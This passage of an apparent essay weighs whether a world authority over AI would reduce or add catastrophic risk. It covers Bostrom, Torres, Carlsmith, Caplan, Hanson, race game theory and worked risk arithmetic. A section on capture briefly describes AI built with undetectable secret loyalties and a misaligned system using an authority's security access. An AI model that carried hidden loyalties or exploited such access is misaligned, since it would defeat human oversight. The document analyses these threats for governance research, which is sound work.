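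| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people decide to use it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More careful study, provided nobody else rushes ahead |

He places a race to build superintelligence in Type 2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted to wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. Better engineering advice would not be enough for these scientists, because they would already know about the danger and would also need some assurance about their rivals.

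Type 0 has the opposite lesson for AI. A world authority could end the race, wait, and still approve a system whose alignment method had an unnoticed flaw. Even perfect coordination would not help, because the error would be technical.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restrict technology, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He settles on the last two because he finds that the first two could only partly stabilize it.

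Stopping technological development altogether would require people to give up inventing almost everything, and Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. He instead favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Alignment research is a natural candidate for a protective technology, although Casper and Nielsen both argue that it can also speed up AI.

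Almost everyone's motives would need to change. If one person could destroy civilisation with a weapon, persuading half the people who would use it does little good. Since nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require, Bostrom finds it plausible that halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. For problems that arise from many small harmful acts, he thinks that an extra 1% of annual income, or perhaps less, might be enough to tempt half the world's population into them. Changing motives helps more when only a few states have the dangerous technology, because a change in one or two governments could then make a large difference.

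This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom describes an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would intervene if someone seemed to be preparing an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Such a system could stop individuals, but it would do little to stop a state that wants to use a devastating weapon itself. A global institution could prohibit all states from using the weapon, inspect them and force any holdouts to comply.

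He also argues that these capacities may have to exist before anyone can see the danger. International agreements can take decades, and the warning before a new weapon spreads could be as short as hours or days. The superpowers lived with an obvious risk of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom calls his argument one reason to build either institution, but he doesn't conclude that the world should. He says little about the arguments against because they are well known, and he leaves others to weigh them. His argument supports only a narrow power to prevent the worst disasters, which a dominant superpower could provide just as well as a world government. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance.

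Preventive policing does not fit AI well at present. Bostrom means it to stop acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, such as blowing up a city, whereas large companies build powerful AI openly and with investors' money. As long as only a few companies can build it, the main gap is in global governance. If ordinary computers could one day run a dangerous system, AI would be more like Bostrom's "easy nukes", and the case for watching individuals would be much stronger.

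### Torres's supersingleton

Phil Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that new technologies with both peaceful and violent uses are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars want states to respond by becoming slightly less liberal and conducting mass surveillance of their citizens. Torres objects that the same technologies weaken states' ability to enforce the law, so state surveillance can't be relied on to solve the problem.

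Torres argues that the only plausible way out is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence, under a new social contract between it and humanity. This gives people a reason to prioritise the control problem, which is how to ensure that an AI more intelligent than humans will improve human wellbeing. The usual argument is that a world authority is needed so that developers will use safe designs. In Torres's version, the AI is the authority, and people can't safely create it until they have solved the control problem. A mistake in this AI would also be worse than one in an ordinary AI, because no higher power could correct it.

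The weak point is the claim that nothing else would work. States would run Bostrom's surveillance system using fairly modest AI, and he thinks they are rapidly getting better at monitoring people, at least in the physical world. If he is right, they might manage well enough without a superintelligent ruler. The supersingleton would also have to arrive before somebody used the weapons it is supposed to control, and building it means taking on the risk from superintelligence to escape the other risks. But Torres does show that someone can strongly want a world authority and still think alignment must come first.

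### Carlsmith's three factors

Carlsmith's framework covers both kinds of work. He says the world's ability to handle the alignment problem depends on three factors. The first is safety progress, the ability to develop more capable AI safely. The second is risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. The third is capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

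He explains them with a simple model. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation estimates its limit, and restraint keeps the developer from exceeding it.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave that contains patches of toxic slime. The explorers have a weak flashlight for finding the slime and a heat lamp that melts it safely, and they must be able to stand still until the way is clear. A better lamp helps little if they can't see the slime or won't stop walking. If they stop but have no lamp, they are safe for as long as they can bear to stay where they are.

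When there are several developers, one that does everything right can still suffer from another's mistake, so restraint has to cover more than one company. That doesn't necessarily require a world authority, since Carlsmith's examples of restraint include a single firm's caution, limits on access to computing power, verifiable agreements, and national law. He is fairly optimistic about national regulation, at least compared with international regulation. He doubts that something like a world government would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI.

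Carlsmith's model also allows coordination to replace alignment. If everyone refrained from building superintelligent agents forever, nobody would need to know how to align one. He calls this a "costly non-failure", because people would avoid disaster but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. He thinks a permanent refusal would be a serious mistake, and that restraint will be too imperfect to last forever anyway. He therefore disagrees with campaigners who want the field to abandon technical work and put all its effort into a ban.

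### Fewer projects: a case of substitutes

Coordination can be a substitute for technical work or a complement to it, depending on what the coordination does. Two measures are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, as with a raincoat and an umbrella, and complements if it makes the other more valuable, as with a printer and ink. Two invented examples show that a world authority could be either.

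Suppose ten independent projects each have a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the total risk is about 40%. An authority that replaced them with one equally careful project would reduce the risk to 5%. If better technical work had already reduced each project's risk to 1%, the total risk would be 9.6% with ten projects and 1% with one.

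| Risk per project | Ten projects | One project | Reduction from having one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5% | About 35 points |
| 1% | 9.6% | 1% | About 9 points |
| Reduction from technical work | About 31 points | 4 points | |

Technical work lowers the risk by about 31 percentage points when there are ten projects, but by only 4 when there is one. Likewise, the authority lowers the risk by less when the projects are already safer. The two are therefore substitutes, although doing both would still be worthwhile if the cost were reasonable, since the risk would be 1%, compared with 5% with the authority alone and 9.6% with technical work alone. They are substitutes only when the reduction is measured in percentage points, because moving to one project removes roughly nine-tenths of the risk in both rows.

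The example assumes that the projects fail independently, but developers often use similar methods and could share the same mistake. If every failure came from one flaw common to all of them, ten projects would be no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that there is a 4% chance of a fatal flaw that all ten share, and enough independent risk to bring each project's total to 5%. The overall risk is then 13.5% rather than 40%, so an authority would reduce the risk far less by closing nine of them.

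It also assumes the surviving project has the same risk as each of the ten had. With no rivals, it could take more care and employ the best people from all ten, or it could become complacent with nobody outside to find its errors. The argument also assumes the ban works. If the official project had a 5% risk and a single secret one had 20%, the total risk would be 24%.

The same arithmetic can test the argument that technical work fails if someone ignores it. The result depends less on whether any project refuses a safer method than on how dangerous the refusing projects are. Suppose nine of the ten projects adopt the method and reduce their risk to 1% each, while the tenth stays at 5%. The total risk falls from 40% to about 13% without any authority. If the tenth is instead a reckless developer with a 30% risk, the total is 36%, and further improvements by the other nine would hardly change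 it.

### More time: a case of complements

An authority could also delay superintelligence. Suppose the risk from building it is 40% today, and each year of technical work during a delay removes about 18% of the remaining risk. After five years, the risk would be about 15%. If each year removed only 9.5%, it would be about 24%. The risk would stay at 40% if researchers learned nothing during the delay, or if there were no delay to give them extra time.

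Delay and technical work are complements here, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. The formula exaggerates this somewhat. Technical work has some value without a pause, because researchers also make progress while development continues, and a pause might reduce other dangers by giving governments time to prepare. Greenblatt's view that part of an agreement's benefit comes from having time to apply safety work fits this example better than the one with ten projects.

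A pause could also slow the research it is meant to help. Alignment researchers learn a lot from working on advanced systems, and a complete shutdown might deny them both those systems and the computing power. Carlsmith wants restraint to leave room for alignment research, including research done by AIs, because human researchers are few and slow. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make humans more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that approach to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. The 0.2 in the formula therefore depends partly on the authority's rules.

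The formula leaves out the harm done by delay. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 argument by Bostrom that considers only people now alive. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, then each year of waiting, some people die who could have been saved. Whether waiting is worthwhile for them then depends on how fast the risk from AI falls compared with their yearly risk of dying from something else, even if the risk from AI starts very high. Bostrom concluded that a delay of a few years at most would usually be in their interest.

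The best delay depends heavily on the yearly risk. Carlsmith reports that Bostrom used 2.5% for the average person, but Carlsmith thinks 0.75% is more accurate. He also thinks future generations deserve a lot of weight, so he applies the same reasoning to the survival of civilisation, assuming a yearly risk of 0.1% from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would remove these other risks entirely, the formula above gives a best delay of about 6 years with Bostrom's figure, 12 with Carlsmith's figure for individuals and 22 with his figure for civilisation. Nobody knows whether alignment research would progress that steadily for two decades, so the longer delays deserve the least confidence.

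They would also be the hardest to enforce. Carlsmith cites an estimate that, as methods improve, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a developer that defied the pause with a tenth as much computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, with fewer people and chips devoted to it, or faster if AIs did the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries that controlled computing power could enforce a pause for at least a few years. For the five-year delay in the example to work, the coalition might have to find projects with a hundredth of the leader's computing power.

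## The argument that a world authority would add danger

A coalition that could find every project with as little as a hundredth of the leader's computing power would know a great deal about what people everywhere do with computers, and it would need the means to stop those projects. Critics of a world authority worry about what would happen to these powers afterwards, how anyone would acquire them, who would evade them, and what the world would lose by waiting.

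### Permanent tyranny

The fear of world government is older than AI. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Modern critics fear that such a despotism might not collapse.

The economist Bryan Caplan discusses the danger of lasting totalitarian rule in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour through terror and control of nearly everything, and they killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan asks whether these governments were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because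 he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions of their subjects starved. The Soviet Union and China changed course because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

Caplan thinks these leaders softened largely because freer countries existed. Senior officials saw that people abroad were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this dilemma, because its officials would have no other country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

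Technology could make such a government even more stable. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of ordinary citizens would add much, because after Stalin the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about inventions that would solve the problem of succession. Brain scans might expose secret doubters inside the ruling party, and medicine might keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

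Bostrom makes a similar point about singletons in general. When one state adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and better-run countries give its reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

Caplan puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5%. He doesn't derive this number from anything. He calls it guesswork and offers it because explicit probabilities make disagreements clearer. He also gives estimates for particular circumstances:

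| Circumstance | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If a single world state has a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, an overall chance of 5% implies at most a 20% chance of a single state. Yet Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. He may have in mind a looser union whose members still count as countries, as in the European Union. Otherwise his overall figure should be well above 5%. The jump from 0.1% to 25% is more relevant to a world authority, but it is one person's judgement and concerns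 a full world state.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agreed that any big step towards world government would probably begin democratically, but he thought there was at least a modest chance that the government would turn totalitarian later, when no countries remained outside it.

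Bostrom suggests as a remedy that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within it, so that people in a failing region could see others doing better. This would help against gradual decline, but less against a tyrant, who could abolish those societies. By contrast, Soviet officials could compare their country with West Germany because the Soviet leadership had no power to abolish West Germany.

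A narrow mandate is a better reply for AI. An authority that can only forbid large training runs has no police force and runs no schools, while Caplan's history is about governments that ran everything. But he also describes how even a narrow body, such as a global environmental agency, would end up running much of its members' economic policy if it had enough power to do its job, since the environment affects so much of the economy. The same could happen with AI, which businesses use for almost every kind of work. A fixed limit on training compute would give officials fewer excuses to expand their powers. But better training methods keep reducing the compute a dangerous system needs, so the authority would have to keep lowering its limit and supervising more people.

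Tyranny could also make AI less safe. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An engineer who found a flaw in a tyrannical authority's main AI might keep quiet. Such regimes can do very well at tasks that mainly need resources and a single priority, as Stalin's did in building an atomic bomb. But alignment depends heavily on people finding and admitting mistakes, so the harm from their fear of reporting them would probably outweigh the benefit of extra resources.

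### Decay

Hanson is more concerned that a world government would slowly stop working. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he separates systems that improve with age from systems that decay. The biosphere and industries with many competing firms keep accumulating innovations, while individual organisms, large software systems, legal codes, old firms and empires tend to become rigid. In software, for example, each new feature makes the parts depend on one another a little more, which makes the next change harder. Eventually the owners replace the system with one written from scratch.

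Hanson leaves open which group global governance belongs to, but some of his evidence is discouraging. Industries innovate much less when very few firms dominate them, and he blames strict regulation for the rising costs that greatly curtailed nuclear power. A later study he added to the post found that ancient states decayed with time. He suggests a very simple and modular system might avoid the problem. One of his readers proposed another version of the narrow mandate, in which a central body would respond to planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to others.

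A decaying world government would also be bad at holding on to power, which partly answers the fear of permanent tyranny. Hanson accepts this in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He thinks existing forms of government could not manage a whole world, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. His worst case is a competent world government with bad goals. He discusses futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If the goal were to preserve the government and keep residents pleased, a futarchy might be very good at preventing rivals while civilisation drifted comfortably towards extinction. Advanced AI might make a government competent in the same way, and so remove the weakness that would otherwise limit a tyranny.

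A more immediate worry is that the authority would decay while people still relied on it. Suppose it capped training compute for ten years and then fell apart. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a developer could by then match today's best systems with about one thirty-thousandth of the compute they need now. Even if the cap slowed that progress, developers might be able to advance suddenly just as the authority stopped supervising them.

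Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of a large human bureaucracy. He is right about singletons in general, since some would be machines or moral codes. But a world authority over AI set up in the near future would need human staff, so it would be a bureaucracy of some kind.

### Capture

An authority that controls all advanced AI would be a target for anyone who wants to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help, but advanced AI could do much of their work. William MacAskill's summary of the paper, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), describes three ways this could happen. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an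 institution, or give them secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

All of this could also happen inside a world authority, and the conspirators would gain more. If they planted a secret loyalty in the only superintelligence on Earth, they might not have to deal with other countries, as they would if they planted it in one country's military AI. The threat could also come from the AI itself. If an agency used a misaligned system to analyse its inspection data and run its security, the system would start with access to the most sensitive computers in the world.

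MacAskill lists several defences. Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and test it thoroughly for hidden loyalties. Strong security could limit even the most senior executives' access. Armed forces could buy their AI from several providers, and several branches of government could oversee it.

Most of these defences would work in an international body, but a joint project with all rivals banned couldn't buy from several providers, because there would be only one. In the example with ten projects, closing nine greatly reduced the risk of an accident, but it would also remove nine systems that might have helped to detect or resist a coup by the tenth. The arithmetic in that example left out this increase in the risk of a coup.

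Member states could replace some of this protection by keeping control of something the project needs. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already have essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain. MacAskill expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, a period when AI improves very rapidly by doing AI research. Chip factories take a long time to build, so the leading project couldn't quickly replace its suppliers. The protection would presumably weaken once superintelligence could build its own chip factories.

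*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that totalitarians might capture a global monitoring and enforcement body, but considers this not particularly likely, partly because the rest of the world would resist. This is reassuring about an inspecting agency whose members keep their own armies, but much less so about a full singleton, which would leave nobody outside to resist.

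### War on the way there

Even a good singleton might be dangerous to create. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines proposals for the United States to race China to superintelligence. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper accepts both beliefs for the sake of argument and concludes that, if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

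Superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence for the advantage to be decisive, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. The rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. Better security could make an attack more likely, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the research has more reason to attack, and a heavily guarded project in a few places is easier to destroy.

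Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this danger in only three situations. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The state might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely because the buildings are so large and use so much electricity. Or its rivals might not attack because they expected to win the race themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

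A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the state did control its AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end American democracy, which it was supposed to protect.

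*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites this work, argues that a race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Supporters of a race may agree with all this and still think they have no choice, because the other side will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman reply that the two sides are in a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to hold back too. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

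Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one-ninth, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that a treaty could work even if verification is far from perfect.

The result depends on how much a state thinks it would gain by racing alone. If a confident government valued that at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. At 10 or more, it would never have a reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a government is most likely to lose control of its AI if its victory is quick and overwhelming. If progress were gradual, control might be easier, but rivals could also keep up and the victory wouldn't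 be decisive. This is persuasive, though a leader could still believe that winning would be both quick and safe.

The danger of war is a strong objection to a singleton that one state creates by force. It is a much weaker objection to an authority that all the main powers agree to, and Katzke and Futerman themselves favour agreed restraint. Many proposals fall between these two, such as a joint project run by the United States and its allies, which the Chinese government might see as little different from an American one. MacAskill suggests that the leaders could promise to share power and benefits and respect other countries' sovereignty. He argues that they would lose little, because a guaranteed 80% of enormous benefits is much better than an 80% chance of all of them and a 20% chance of none. But outsiders would need a reason to believe the promise, since they might have no way to enforce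 it once the project succeeded.

### Secret projects

A ban stops the developers who obey it. The work that continues may then be done by people who are willing to break the law, can't ask outsiders to check their systems, and have to hurry before somebody finds them.

How much this matters depends on how many secret projects the ban itself creates. Suppose three licensed companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the total risk is about 14%. An authority replaces them with one project that also has a 5% risk, but the ban might drive a group into hiding, where its project would have a 30% risk. The ban still reduces the total risk if the chance of this happening is below about one in three. With twenty companies instead of three, the ban would reduce the total risk even if it were certain to drive one group into hiding.

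MacAskill recognises that states would have strong incentives to cheat, because a few months of secret work during an intelligence explosion might be enough to leap ahead of everyone else. But he thinks it would be very hard to hide this work from a competitor, given how well states can spy on each other. Countries could then respond to each other's cheating, and cooperation is much easier to achieve in repeated games like this. Katzke and Futerman also expect electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers to reveal a secret project.

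These replies are strongest while superintelligence requires the largest data centres. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or needed much less compute. MacAskill similarly thinks that laws against rapid progress from software alone would be hard to enforce. A permanent ban would therefore probably become easier to evade over time. A joint project has an advantage over a simple ban here because it can hire many of the specialists a secret project would need.

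### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues against a delay of more than a few years. His argument is a bigger problem for a world authority than for a single company, because an authority that is too cautious delays every developer instead of just one. Its officials would also expect to be blamed for a disaster they had permitted, but not much for a cure that arrived ten years late. Hanson's example of nuclear power suggests that regulators can remain too cautious for decades.

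The earlier example of a delay, in which the risk from superintelligence starts at 40% and falls by about 18% a year, gives some idea of the cost. Assume that people otherwise have a 0.75% chance of dying each year, the figure Carlsmith prefers, and that safe superintelligence would end that risk. A person alive today would then have these chances of surviving until superintelligence arrives and getting through its arrival safely:

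| Delay | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5 years | 82% |
| 12 years | 88% |
| 30 years | 80% |
| 68 years | 60% |

On these assumptions, an authority could wait far too long and still do better for people now alive than one that didn't wait at all. But with Bostrom's figure of 2.5% a year, a delay of about 20 years would be as bad for them as no delay. For old and seriously ill people, a much shorter delay would be as bad. A decaying authority might also fail to keep safety research going at the assumed pace.

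Progress can also continue without superintelligence, since a pause would still allow medical research and work with AI systems below the authority's limits. If those systems cured many diseases, each year of waiting would do less harm. Whether they would do so depends on how strict the limits are, which is another reason to keep the authority's mandate narrow.

### Temporary arrangements

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set term, for example 20 years, unless renewed. Since AI could fit a great deal of thinking and activity into one year, the term could also end after a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson expressed a similar idea in a letter to James Madison, writing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

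A more practical precedent is Intelsat, a multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which came into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

An expiry date would help with several of the dangers. States could let a decaying authority lapse, and an authority that had delayed AI for too long would have to defend its record. States that feared domination might also find it easier to sign. But unlike Intelsat, which had no power to coerce its members, a body in charge of the world's only superintelligence could refuse to expire. The date would bind it only if the members kept enough power to enforce it. An expiry date could also end an authority that was still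 needed, if a few states blocked its renewal, and states that expected it to end might prepare in advance to race.

### Which objections apply to which authority

These dangers depend a good deal on how much power the authority has:

| Danger | Agreed rules | Inspecting agency | Joint project with rivals banned | Full singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent tyranny | Very low | Low, unless its powers grow | High if it builds superintelligence | Highest |
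| Decay | Rules become outdated | Inspections become a formality | No competitor reveals its mistakes | The whole world may stagnate |
| Capture | Little to capture | Sensitive data about every large developer | The most powerful AI in the world | Everything |
| War during its creation | Low | Low to moderate | High if major powers are left out | Highest if one state imposes it |
| Secret work | Cheating is easy but the rules forbid less | Moderate, depending on access | High, since all outside work is illegal | Lower if it can watch everyone |
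| Excessive delay | Low | Low, unless it can forbid training | High | High |

The first two degrees avoid most of the danger, but they have the least power over a developer who refuses to comply. The joint project could acquire a singleton's power by building superintelligence, while the states outside it would still be strong enough to attack it or compete with it in secret. A joint project limited to safety research, and barred from building superintelligence, would be less likely to be captured or to provoke a war.

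### A break-even calculation

Even a serious danger of tyranny could be worth accepting if the danger from AI were much greater. Caplan himself says that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. But he doubts that people can recognise such situations, since few of the problems that past movements called intolerable proved to be so.

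Suppose that a world authority would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone from 20% to 8%. Suppose also that lock-in under a permanent tyranny would be 80% as bad as extinction, and that without the authority there would be no risk of lock-in. Give a good future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, so that lock-in is worth 0.2. The expected value without the authority is 0.80. With the authority, the chance of surviving is 0.92, and each percentage point of lock-in among the surviving futures removes 0.8 of a point from their value. If *L* is the chance of lock-in, given survival, the two are equal when:

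0.92 × (1 − 0.8*L*) = 0.80

*L* is then 0.12 / (0.92 × 0.8), or about 16%. The authority makes the future better if it adds less than this to the chance of lock-in, and worse if it adds more. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| AI catastrophe without the authority | With it | Lock-in compared with extinction | Added lock-in that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 80% as bad | 16 points |
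| 20% | 8% | 40% as bad | 33 points |
| 20% | 8% | 150% as bad | 9 points |
| 45% | 19% | 80% as bad | 40 points |
| 2% | 0.8% | 80% as bad | 1.5 points |

The row with lock-in at 150% reflects Caplan's suggestion that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The row that starts at 45% uses Greenblatt's later estimates for a race and for a strong agreement. His agreement involves no world authority, so the row shows only how much extra tyranny would be tolerable if an authority achieved the same reduction in risk.

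Caplan's estimates of the risk of tyranny rise by about 25 percentage points when the number of countries falls to one. If creating a world state had this effect, a full singleton would fail the test in the original example but pass it on Greenblatt's figures. The comparison is only rough, because the tyranny Caplan considers lasts at least a thousand years but might not be permanent. His 25% figure is also of little use for judging an inspecting agency, which would leave the number of countries unchanged.

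Assuming that a world without an authority has no risk of lock-in understates the danger of a race, whose winner might end up ruling the world, as Forethought argues. Caplan doubted this in 2008 because he thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. He could be right if AI advances gradually, but a short lead might be enough in an intelligence explosion. If the chance of lock-in, given survival, were 20% with a race, the authority in the original example would still be worth creating with a chance of up to about 34%. An authority that the main powers founded together, with real limits on its leaders, might even be less likely than a race to end in lock-in, and the fear of tyranny would then be a reason to create it.

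## Mathematical models of AI races

How dangerous a race becomes depends partly on how developers respond to their rivals, which game theory studies. A game-theoretic model has players, their possible choices, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff is a number for how much the player values the result. Modelers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. A model can show which features of a race make developers careless, and so what a world authority would have to change. It can't predict what the United States or China will do, because its results depend on its assumptions.

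### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs in two games that differ in only one number.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

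In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. In the assurance game, which is the "trust dilemma" that Katzke and Futerman describe, racing is the best reply only to a rival that races. Joint restraint and joint racing are both Nash equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

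An authority has to do more in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so the authority has to impose a penalty greater than 1. In an assurance game, inspectors may only need to show each state that the other is holding back.

Supporters of an AI race tend to assume that it is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that they may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, classifies AI development as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and considers it much harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons. His paper is preliminary, and its conclusion depends on racing being the better choice whatever others do, which critics of this model deny.

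Some company leaders talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks are weak evidence, because a company that intended to cheat would have good reason to say the same thing.

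Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate if they play it repeatedly, because each can punish a betrayal in the next round. Dasdan notes that this requires patient players, a game without an end, and actions that everyone can observe. A race to superintelligence may not meet the second condition, because the winner could be strong enough to prevent another round.

### Racing to the precipice

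Real developers can decide how careful to be, as well as whether to race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision about care.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

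A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) observes that giving every team 0 after a disaster assumes that the disaster harms them all equally.

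Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The AI works with probability *s*, and the loser then gets 1 − *e*, so this option is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake the leader by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and this option is worth almost *s* − Δ.

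Overtaking is better if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the smaller of Δ/*e* and 1, because it would lose the race if it were more careful and take extra risk for no benefit if it were less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and apply it to any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the best two. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model.

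A lead of 0.3 means that the leader's advantage is worth 30% of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The result then depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader were more careful and chose a safety level of 0.8, letting it win would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the other team, but overtaking it would be worth almost 0.5. At a safety level of 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, so the other team no longer gains by cutting corners.

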